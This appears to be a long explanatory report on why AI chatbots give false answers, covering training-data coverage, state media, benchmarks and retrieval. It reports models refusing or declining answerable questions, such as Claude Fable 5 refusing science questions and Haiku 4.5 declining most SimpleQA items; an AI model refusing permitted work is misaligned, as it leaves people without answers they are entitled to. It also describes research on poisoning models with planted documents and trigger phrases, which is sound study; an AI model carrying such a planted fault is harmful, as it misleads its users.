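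Other results suggest that repetition matters. The works that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which could also recall less famous works. The smallest of the three, Llama 3.2 1B, produced 215 references, and the checking software could verify 22 of them. Eight of its nine references for political science were to one book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

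References are a hard test because one wrong detail in the title, authors, year or publisher lowers the score. The models had no search tool. The prompt told them to provide ten references and no commentary, which left them almost no room to abstain. An assistant that can look up a library catalogue should do far better.

The comparison between topics also isn't quite fair. A model can answer the question about climate change with ten famous papers out of 1.2 million, but for rural school dropout it has to recall almost a third of everything published. Part of the difference may come from the task rather than from how often each paper appears in the training data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model will tend to list the references it is surest of, and that their count of works mixes the number of facts on a topic with how often each one appears. They also couldn't vary coverage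 and model size independently, so their result is a correlation.

The first author, Matthew Smith, co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. His coauthors compared its verdicts with human judgements, excluding his ratings. The verdicts matched the judgements 94.4% of the time. Every disagreement was over a real work that SourceVerify had failed to confirm, so the scores are more likely to be slightly too low than too high.

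### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't produce

A model can get a fact from its training data wrong because it never stored the fact or because it can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that large models have often stored the fact but can't recall it when asked. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. If the model completed the fact correctly in most attempts, they counted it as stored. They then asked about the same fact without the surrounding text.

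GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% of them without reasoning before they answered. For example, a model may correctly state that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. It often picks the right name in a multiple-choice question, which suggests that it has stored the fact.

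These leading models were nearly as likely to have stored rare facts as popular ones, but they recalled the rare facts much less often, with a gap that was often more than 25 percentage points. When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. Current assistants often reason before answering, so the figures without reasoning probably understate how much they can recall.

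The standard for recall was also strict. A model had to answer four questions about each fact, two in each direction, and get each one right on most attempts. A reader who asks one question in the easier direction would see fewer failures. However, developers use Wikipedia heavily in training, and facts from a local newspaper may not be stored nearly as often.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) traced a similar failure to the training data. The model OLMo 2 13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul, but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. The researchers counted names in Dolma, the public text used to train OLMo models. They found that the models recognised such facts more readily when the more frequent name came first. When both names were very frequent, the order made no significant difference.

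About two thirds of the people, places and other named things they counted appeared fewer than 1,000 times in that enormous collection, and only about 5% appeared more than 100,000 times. Most possible questions therefore concern things with modest coverage. The training data contain a true answer to many of these questions, but whether the reader gets it can depend on how she words her question.

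The theorem doesn't count these failures because its memorising model recalls everything it has read. The bound therefore covers only errors about facts missing from the training documents. Real models also make errors about facts that appeared in true documents they were trained on, and adding another true document may or may not help.

### The same fact in another language

A fact may also be well covered in English but barely covered in the reader's language. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked an earlier OLMo model with 7 billion parameters about the same 1,197 facts in twelve languages. To estimate how often each fact occurred in the training text in a given language, they counted the documents in that language that contained both parts of the fact, such as "France" and "Paris".

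The model reached about 80% accuracy in English early in pretraining and then hardly improved. Its accuracy in most other languages stayed far lower. Across all twelve languages, the chance of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of documents containing the fact (correlation 0.93). In Russian, the model was nearly always right about facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

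Knowledge passes from English to other languages, but not reliably. In Catalan, the model got 384 facts right even though they fell below the frequency that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English. Languages in the Latin alphabet benefited across more kinds of fact, perhaps because many names look the same in English. These cases were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on, so some may have been guesses.

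This was a single model trained mostly on English, and models trained on more balanced text may do better. But none of the twelve languages is among the worst covered. Catalan and Ukrainian have far more text online than most languages. Smith and colleagues, who tested only English, warn that the effect of coverage could change substantially for languages with orders of magnitude less text. Someone who asks in such a language about her own town may face the smallest coverage of all, and she may have few other places to look up the answer.

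### Models that search and abstain

A base model asked about arbitrary facts would still make errors even if every training document were true. The assistants people use have had post-training, and many can search the web. When they lack a fact, they can abstain or, if they have search, look it up, and no theorem requires them to state a falsehood instead. GPT-5 mini abstained on most of the questions in SimpleQA, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. That result alone can't show whether the right answers were missing from its training data or present and not recalled.

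An experiment could separate the two. A developer could invent several thousand people and write only true documents about them, with none, one, ten or a thousand documents per person. The developer would mix these documents, in several languages, into a large model's pretraining text and then post-train the model as usual. Testers would ask the model about every person, first without search, then with a search engine that could find the answer, and finally with one that couldn't. Smith and colleagues call for pretraining experiments of this kind, in which coverage varies independently of model size.

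The most important figure would be the share of false answers about people who appear nowhere in the training data. If it were close to zero, even when search fails, the model would have learned to abstain where, according to the theorem, a base model will guess. The share of false answers about people who do appear would show how often the model errs despite having a true document in its training data. Testers would also have to report abstentions for both groups, because a model that refused every question would give no false answers.

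Leading developers have their own training text, so they could get a rougher answer without training a model. They could take questions with known answers, count the training documents that support each answer, and publish how often their models answer correctly, answer incorrectly or decline to answer at each level of support. Gu and his coauthors did much of this for nanochat. For a current assistant, the most useful finding would be how often it declines to answer when no document contains the answer.

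## What models assert when training data conflict, are slanted or are planted

The theorems in the previous section assume that every training document is true. Real documents contradict one another, and some repeat the same falsehood because a government or a propagandist wanted them to. Training on such documents might favor true statements, since these fit together and mistakes often don't, or it might produce a model that repeats whatever is common and consistent in its data, true or false.

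### Training on right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch. His main training text contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text, the wrong solutions contained unrelated random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

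He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution:

share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(false) over every possible wrong solution]

Krestnikov generated the errors with a program, so he could list every wrong solution it might have written for each problem, about 12 on average. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

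When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave 59.0% of the probability to the correct solutions, a modest preference for the truth. Three smaller models showed no preference on this text, but the measure is biased against very small models because they assign some probability to solutions they have never encountered.

When the false solutions followed a consistent rule, none of the four models tended to assign higher probability to the true ones. Their scores ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, below 50% mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

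One plausible reason is that correct solutions follow the same rules in all 5,000 problems, so learning to solve one helps a model predict the next. A consistent false rule helps in the same way, but random errors don't. Krestnikov first explained the difference by compression, because a rule takes less room to store than a long list of unrelated errors. Neither of the two experiments he designed to confirm this did so, and he now treats compression only as the idea that motivated his work.

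Another experiment suggests that it matters whether a model can predict the error. Krestnikov trained larger models on arithmetic and varied how the wrong answers in the training text were chosen. The table shows the share of probability that the models assigned to the correct answer.

| How the text chose the wrong answer | 418 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 56.6% |
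| By one consistent rule | 50.2% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of a number in the problem | 44.7% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers | 97.9% | 99.0% |

When a digit in the problem determined the error, the correct answer got less than half the probability. It was still more probable than the wrong answer that followed from the digit, and Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had moved towards the false system or their arithmetic predictions had just become less certain. The preference for truth over random errors was no stronger in the largest model than in one about a seventh of its size, but he trained the largest models only briefly.

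The main result also had one exception. When a false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, models favored the correct solution, which got 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov doesn't know which property of that rule made the difference.

### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

Researchers usually test for a preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer and counting how often the model assigns the correct one a higher probability. The model that scored 59.0% gets 87.4% on this measure.

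Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong, but can't remember which wrong solution went with which problem. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the other 50% over 12 wrong ones, about 4% each. The correct solution wins every pairwise comparison, although the model doesn't favour truth. Krestnikov estimates that pairwise measures exaggerated the preference for correct solutions three- to fourfold in his main experiment, and he has withdrawn the earlier claims that depended on them. When he went from one false rule to two, for example, the pairwise score rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct solutions' share of probability stayed at about 48%.

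However, a reader sees one answer, not the probabilities of all the possible answers, so she benefits when errors in the training data are random rather than consistent. If no single wrong answer is very probable, the correct answer may still be the most probable one. When the models wrote their own solutions to test problems, the 86-million-parameter model trained on random errors solved 52.8%, while the one trained on consistent errors solved 35.5%.

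The more often a consistent falsehood appeared in the training data, the more often the model preferred it. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. These figures are not exaggerated, because the rule allows only one wrong solution per problem. Random errors had to be far more numerous to do similar damage. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the model gave the correct one 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would have given by copying the frequencies in the training data. Forty websites that copy one wrong casualty figure are therefore probably more dangerous than forty that each make a different mistake.

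### From arithmetic to facts about the world

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are much larger than his. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject, because a model can learn rules that produce the correct answers. A stranger's birthday doesn't follow from any rule, so a model choosing between two dates can use only how often each appears and the surrounding text.

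But unlike separate arithmetic problems, facts about the world support one another. A few pages that give Tokyo as the capital of France would conflict with timetables, novels and news reports. Krestnikov ran a related test on 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo" in the false versions. His models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs. Because he made the same replacements everywhere, the false paragraphs supported one another just as well as the true ones did. So the experiment doesn't show what happens when a falsehood contradicts a large body of accurate text.

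Larger models pick up information about truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that they do so because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, so tracking whether a text has been true so far helps a model predict the rest. In Llama 3 8B, a probe of the model's internal activity separated true from false statements about the languages people speak with over 95% accuracy. If the paper's theory is right, a model given several false sentences will use the same information to continue with another falsehood.

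Models may also learn to recognise what sounds true. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gave models examples of obviously true or false claims, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models did not get steadily better at telling these apart as pretraining went on. A well-written falsehood sounds true, so more pretraining alone can't be relied on to help models detect it.

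### State media in the training data

Governments can make a message common and consistent. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how such messages reach chatbots, using China as their main case.

Researchers gathered 530,694 newspaper articles based on Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text. About 3.1 million of its 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, between 3% and 24% matched.

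Companies don't publish the training text of commercial models, so the researchers tested what those models had memorised. They took 20-word phrases typical of the state's articles and gave several OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

This suggests that the models trained on such text, but not that it changed their answers. To test that, Waight and colleagues gave the open model Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on one of three kinds of Chinese document: scripted news, other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, or a random sample of other web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's nearly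 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text had a weaker effect in the same direction.

After training on 64,000 documents, the model trained on scripted news produced output that described China as a democracy and not an autocracy. The output of the model trained on the random sample still described it as autocratic. The scripted articles had more effect than other state-controlled coverage of the same events, so the Chinese language and the choice of topics can't fully explain the result. However, the experiment's conditions favored a large effect, because Llama 2 had little Chinese text in its original training and was trained on the new articles last. A commercial model is trained on such articles mixed with far more other text.

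The researchers therefore also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers, translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. When a language model did the judging, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, higher than for less capable models from the same companies. The difference also appeared with questions that real users had asked. These models are now old, but the researchers report repeating the audit with the newest models available when the paper came out.

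Finally, they examined 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. In countries with a less free press, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and people who write in the local language might think better of their own government. Waight and her coauthors accept that the findings of each study have other possible explanations, but think state control of the media best explains all of them together.

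If a model calls a country a democracy in one language and an autocracy in another, a reader who knows only one of the languages won't discover that the answer depends on the language. A favourable answer may still be true, but she could easily have believed otherwise, and Pritchard thinks that kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge.

Slant can also come from text that no government coordinated. Ceron and colleagues compared the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues with the positions that three families of open models expressed. The two were strongly correlated (0.88), and most of the base models already showed the pattern. A correlation across only eight issues can't establish that the documents caused the models' positions, but the Llama 2 experiment makes that plausible. Fine-tuning could add to the slant, since the example dialogues used to fine-tune Olmo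 3 contained about six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with fewer than two in its pretraining text.

### Languages with few other sources

State media can make up a much larger share of the text in less widely used languages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another public collection of training text, and found 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose content a government controls.

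State media accounted for 17.8% of the Uyghur text, and 58.5% of those pages came from controlled outlets, which therefore supplied about a tenth of the Uyghur text. State media supplied 7.8% of the Belarusian text, again mostly from controlled outlets. Their share of the Chinese text was 0.2%. This is lower than the figure from CulturaX because this study counted pages on the outlets' own websites, not copies elsewhere.

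The label "controlled" doesn't always mean that the local government controls the outlet, or that an article is false. The database behind these labels has classed the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, as controlled since 2025. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, the state media share is more than 6%, and all of it comes from independent broadcasters.

State media made up only 0.19% of the English pages in 2025, but the share of state media pages that came from controlled outlets had risen from 39% in 2013 to 93%. The sharpest rise began in late 2024, as many independent publishers stopped allowing crawlers to collect their pages while controlled outlets mostly still allowed it.

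Someone who asks a chatbot in Uyghur about her region may therefore get an answer based on only a few documents, many of them coordinated by a government, unless knowledge from English text carries over.

### Planted documents

A state news service publishes enormous amounts of text, but someone who wants to influence a particular answer might need much less. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden fault. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

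Planting 250 documents was enough to cause the fault in models of every size tested, though 100 was too few. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the planted documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text. Most people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to attack. In a separate experiment, additional training on clean text slowly weakened the fault.

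The trigger phrase in these results appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other documents counteract the planted ones, and the results don't show that 250 web pages can make a model assert a falsehood. A huge number of true statements would contradict a false one about the capital of France, but there might be none to contradict a false one about a small town's treasurer. The number of planted documents needed to change an answer probably depends on how many true ones there are, so the easiest answers to change may be those about rare facts, which models already get wrong.

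*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training data with medical misinformation. Harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them increased by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a hospital that looked only at those scores would have had no warning. The researchers also built a filter that compared the model's answers with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

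Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false documents. At the reported dose of 1,000 documents, the models chose the planted answer to a direct question at least 95.8% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made choices that fit the planted answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents.

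Tian and Rizoiu trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts exaggerated the number of people arrested for arson. Some models did not repeat the false number but still said that people had been arrested for arson. A tester who asked only for the number would have concluded that the misinformation had not affected these models.

### Chatbots and foreign propaganda

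Unlike those experiments, which controlled what the models read, audits of commercial chatbots can't easily show where a false answer came from, but they do show what users receive. The best-known audit is by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods and rates news sources. In March 2025 it reported on Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network tries to influence chatbots rather than persuade people directly. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, according to a copy of NewsGuard's report in the AI Incident Database.

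A newer test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard was more encouraging. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), researchers took 15 false claims spread by Russia, China or Iran since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the claim was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July.

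The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. One of Meta AI's answers attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The answer mentioned that there was no official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph.

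NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant results on the first page repeated the false claim. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. So on these questions, a chatbot was the better choice for someone who would otherwise read only the first page of results.

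The two audits are not enough to conclude that the problem has largely gone away since 2025, because they used different claims and different sets of chatbots. With only 15 claims in each, a few unusual ones could also change the result noticeably. In addition, NewsGuard had already investigated every claim in the newer test and found it false. The political scientist Morgan Wack, whom NPR interviewed, found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A test that uses only claims somebody has checked will tend to miss such cases.

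### Is training or retrieval to blame?

The chatbots in the newer audit could search the web, and the question about the monastery concerned an event only weeks old. Their training data is unlikely to have covered it, so their correct answers probably came from retrieval. The audit is therefore weak evidence about whether training enables models to distinguish true claims from false ones, though training may have made the models less likely to rely on certain websites.

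Retrieval can also lead chatbots to repeat more false claims. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that the chatbots NewsGuard audited in August 2025 repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero because they had begun to search the web. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* attributes the increase in false claims to chatbots treating unreliable websites as credible.

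The increase is only partly due to chatbots no longer declining to answer, because a larger share of their answers were also false. In 2024, they answered 69% of the questions and repeated a falsehood on 18% of all questions, so about 26% of their answers were false. In 2025, they answered every question, and 35% of their answers were false.

Retrieved state media can change answers as well. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media, and the models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write for foreigners. In another audit, NewsGuard asked chatbots, in Mandarin, how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Mandarin site of the Russian outlet Sputnik and repeated its false claim that more than a third of the population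 had signed.

Some differences between chatbots come from neither source. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time to debunk false claims that favoured China, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. The 53% is therefore weak evidence of how often their statements are false, and it may reflect Chinese regulation more than training data. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* concludes that technical and market conditions can't fully explain how Chinese models differ from others, though it can't rule out that training data contribute.

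An auditor could separate these causes by asking a chatbot each question twice, once with search on and once with it off, and saving the pages it retrieved. If a false answer appeared only with search on, the developer would need to fix how the system ranks and reads web pages. If it appeared both times, the developer would have to examine the training data or later training. Users usually can't run this test, and few published audits report it.

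### What developers can do about the data

Filters for quality and duplicates work best against errors that are messy or copied exactly. Coordinated falsehoods, which Krestnikov's models did not reject, are often neither. Blacklists of propaganda sites, like the one used for TildeOpen, catch only some propaganda. A blacklist of known government and news websites would have caught only 12% of the documents in CulturaX that matched Chinese state media. Software that searches for the state's phrasing could find more of them, but it needs a collection of the original scripts.

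Removing state media would also remove accurate reports about sport and weather, and almost a fifth of the text in Uyghur. It may be better to add text than to remove it. Developers could pay independent publishers who have blocked crawlers, or have good sources translated into languages with little text. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in training data can greatly improve a model's answers about false claims. But fact-checkers have to write those articles first, and they rarely write about small towns.

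Developers also can't assume that adding clean text will dilute planted documents, since the same 250 documents worked in models of very different sizes. The filter in the medical experiment is a second defence, and it would catch some errors whatever their origin.

### A test on large models

No published experiment shows whether a large model's answers depend on the reliability of conflicting documents or only on their number. *Layer of Truth* (2025) describes part of a suitable method. It continues the pretraining of an existing model on true and false versions of the same facts, varies the proportion of false ones, and tracks which version the model favors. But the added text contains only these statements, whereas a falsehood on the web appears among many other documents that may contradict it.

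A developer could extend the previous section's proposed experiment on invented people. Each person would have a true birthplace, but between 10% and 90% of the documents that mention it would give a false one. In the first group, each person's false documents would name many different towns. In the second, they would all name the same town. In the third, they would also all name the same town, but other documents about the person's school, parents and neighbours would fit only the true birthplace.

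The developer would train models of several sizes on this text, from a billion parameters to the largest it could afford, and question them without search before and after post-training. To avoid the mistake in pairwise tests, it would measure the probability the models assign to every town named in the documents. It would also record the models' written answers.

If the probability of the true birthplace matched its share of the documents in all three groups, the models would only be reflecting how often each birthplace appears. If it exceeded that share only in the first group, large models would be behaving like Krestnikov's small ones, which reject scattered errors but keep consistent ones. The most encouraging result would be for the true birthplace to be the most probable answer in the third group even when most documents contradict it, and for this to happen more often in larger models.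 The models would then be using other information they learned about a person to reject the false claim.

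## Do test results predict the answer a reader gets?

Testers can measure how often a system is wrong without knowing why. The result helps a reader only if the measured accuracy holds for her question, in her wording, on the day she asks. In 2026, published accuracy figures for chatbots ranged from 12% on hard personal finance questions to almost 96% on same-day news, but the two tests had very little in common.

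### What the benchmarks count

The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests what models can recall about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so Fable 5.2 must have got about 12% wrong and given no clear answer to the other 9%. When it did give a clear answer, it was right about 87% of the time. The best net score was barely above zero when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test thirteen months earlier. The company has since made the test harder by removing questions that had become too easy.

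Fable 5.2 looks much worse on the benchmark's other measure, the hallucination rate. Of every 21 questions it didn't get right, it answered about 12 wrongly, a rate of 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. But a model can do well on this measure without knowing much. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate (1%), so it must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

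In that earlier table, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44 to Fable 5.1's 43. Fable 5.1 therefore got about 24% wrong. GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the top three for accuracy, so it got at most 65% right and at most 21% wrong. With a penalty of three points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%, Fable 5.1 would score about −5 and GPT-6 Astra at least 2. Someone who can check the answers might still prefer Fable 5.1, because it gets more of them right.

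Models also decline questions for reasons other than ignorance. Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions because of Anthropic's protective policies. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions and ranked second when the testing company Vals AI passed the refused questions to an older Claude model. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 56% and ranked 94th.

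Google and the research group Epoch AI score SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions, differently. Google, which created the set, averages the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right, using a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. A model that got 40% of the questions right and declined the rest would score 57, while one that got 45% right and the rest wrong would score 45. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Epoch AI reports only the share of all questions a model gets right, which would put the second model first.

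Since August 2026, Epoch AI has also added to each question an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." The average share of questions that models declined to answer fell from 15% to under 1% with the instruction. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined 82% and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. The instruction makes it easier to compare how much models know, but few people add anything similar to their own questions. Someone who asks Haiku 4.5 a question of this kind without the instruction will usually get no answer, and the answers they do get are probably more reliable than its score suggests.

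Many of these questions are in the benchmark because earlier models got them wrong. That keeps the benchmark useful for ranking models but makes its scores a poor guide to how well models answer common questions.

Google's FACTS suite covers several kinds of task, including recall, search, answering from supplied documents and interpreting pictures. In the results Google DeepMind (2025) published that December, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 68.8%. It made 55% fewer errors than its predecessor in the search test but 35% fewer in the recall test, so the improvement a reader notices depends on which task she gives it.

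### The same chatbots under different conditions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search switched on. For two weeks in February, they generated 150 questions a day from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and gave each question five possible answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0% and GPT-5 85.0%. They also tested what happened when they changed the conditions:

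| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From the other five languages to Hindi | 89–91% | 79% |
| From multiple choice to written answers | 87% | 70–71% |
| From search on to search off | 89–97% | 51–61% |
| From accurate questions to ones with a false detail | 88–96% | 19–70% |

Any of these changes could make an impressive score mediocre, and the last could make it terrible. The false details were small mistakes that readers could easily make themselves, such as attributing a statement to the wrong person. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of them but answered correctly only 55% of the time. Grok 4 detected 59% but answered correctly 70% of the time, because its search often found the correct facts anyway.

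The chatbots understood Hindi well, but their searches often led them to English pages. When Suzgun and colleagues asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one model answered 10%, based on an English industry website. The researchers marked this wrong because the BBC's Hindi article had given 7%. A reader might reasonably accept either figure. About a third of all errors in the study occurred when a chatbot used a relevant page whose details differed from the BBC's. Some of these may be disagreements between sources.

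In other respects, the test was easier than ordinary use. The BBC's reporting is easy to find online, and each question stated the date. The chatbots would probably do worse on a local newspaper's stories, since they already did worse on local, transport and education news than on other topics.

### How graders arrive at an error rate

Most benchmark questions have a one-line answer, but a chatbot may write several paragraphs. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the failures therefore involved only bias or sources.

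Even the 36% is compatible with most of the individual claims being true. If an answer contains n claims, and each has an independent probability e of being false, the probability that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each answer makes ten claims and each claim independently has a 4.4% chance of being wrong, about 36% of answers will contain at least one error. A tester would therefore report 95.6% accuracy when counting claims but 64% when counting answers. The first figure is more relevant to a voter who only wants to know where her polling station is. Forum AI's results were six months old by the time of the election, so many voters may have used newer versions of the chatbots.

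The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used a similarly broad definition of failure in 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and judged more than 3,000 answers. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was a problem in 31%, factual accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

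One of the broadcasters, Germany's DW, found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions. Each broadcaster's journalists asked the questions and judged the answers, so it is hard to tell whether DW received worse answers or marked them more strictly. The BBC had run a smaller test in December 2024, in which 45 of its journalists judged answers to 100 questions. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study* reports that 51% of those answers had significant problems. The fall to 45% doesn't show that the chatbots improved, because the questions, languages and judges had all changed.

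The 2026 study of financial answers used an even stricter standard, passing an answer only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, published the study in September as *Artificial Authority*. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions, five times each. The 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average, with 54% on the easiest questions and 12% on the hardest, which combined several tax rules.

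More than half of the failures were answers that left something out. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and out-of-date rules for a little over 1%. Saturn had good reason to count omissions, because leaving out a deadline can cost someone money. But a person who reads that chatbots are wrong 57% of the time will probably imagine false statements rather than omissions. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that the public shouldn't rely on general chatbots. Broadcasters have a similar conflict of interest, since they compete with chatbots for their audience.

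The consumer organisation Which? used search trends to choose 15 common money questions, put them to five free AI tools and had experts assess the answers. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. These figures are closer to what an ordinary user of free tools might experience, but 15 questions can't cover much of personal finance.

Some tests require a judgement as well as a fact. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford Cyber Policy Center, describes a study in which 15 models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's fact-checkers had given a claim. Careful people could disagree about which of two neighbouring ratings a claim deserves, so a low score doesn't mean that a model would often call a false claim true.

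Other tests consist entirely of questions about falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time in January, and NPR found in July that six chatbots debunked foreign propaganda about three quarters of the time. Most questions people ask aren't about circulating false claims, so neither figure is an error rate for questions in general.

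### Old versions, free versions and apps

Research can take so long to publish that few people still use the products it tested. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* publicised a health study in 2026, but the researchers had questioned five chatbots in February 2025. They also chose subjects prone to misinformation, such as vaccines and stem cells. The study is good evidence that chatbots gave bad answers on those subjects in early 2025, but weak evidence of how a current model would answer a question about a sprained ankle.

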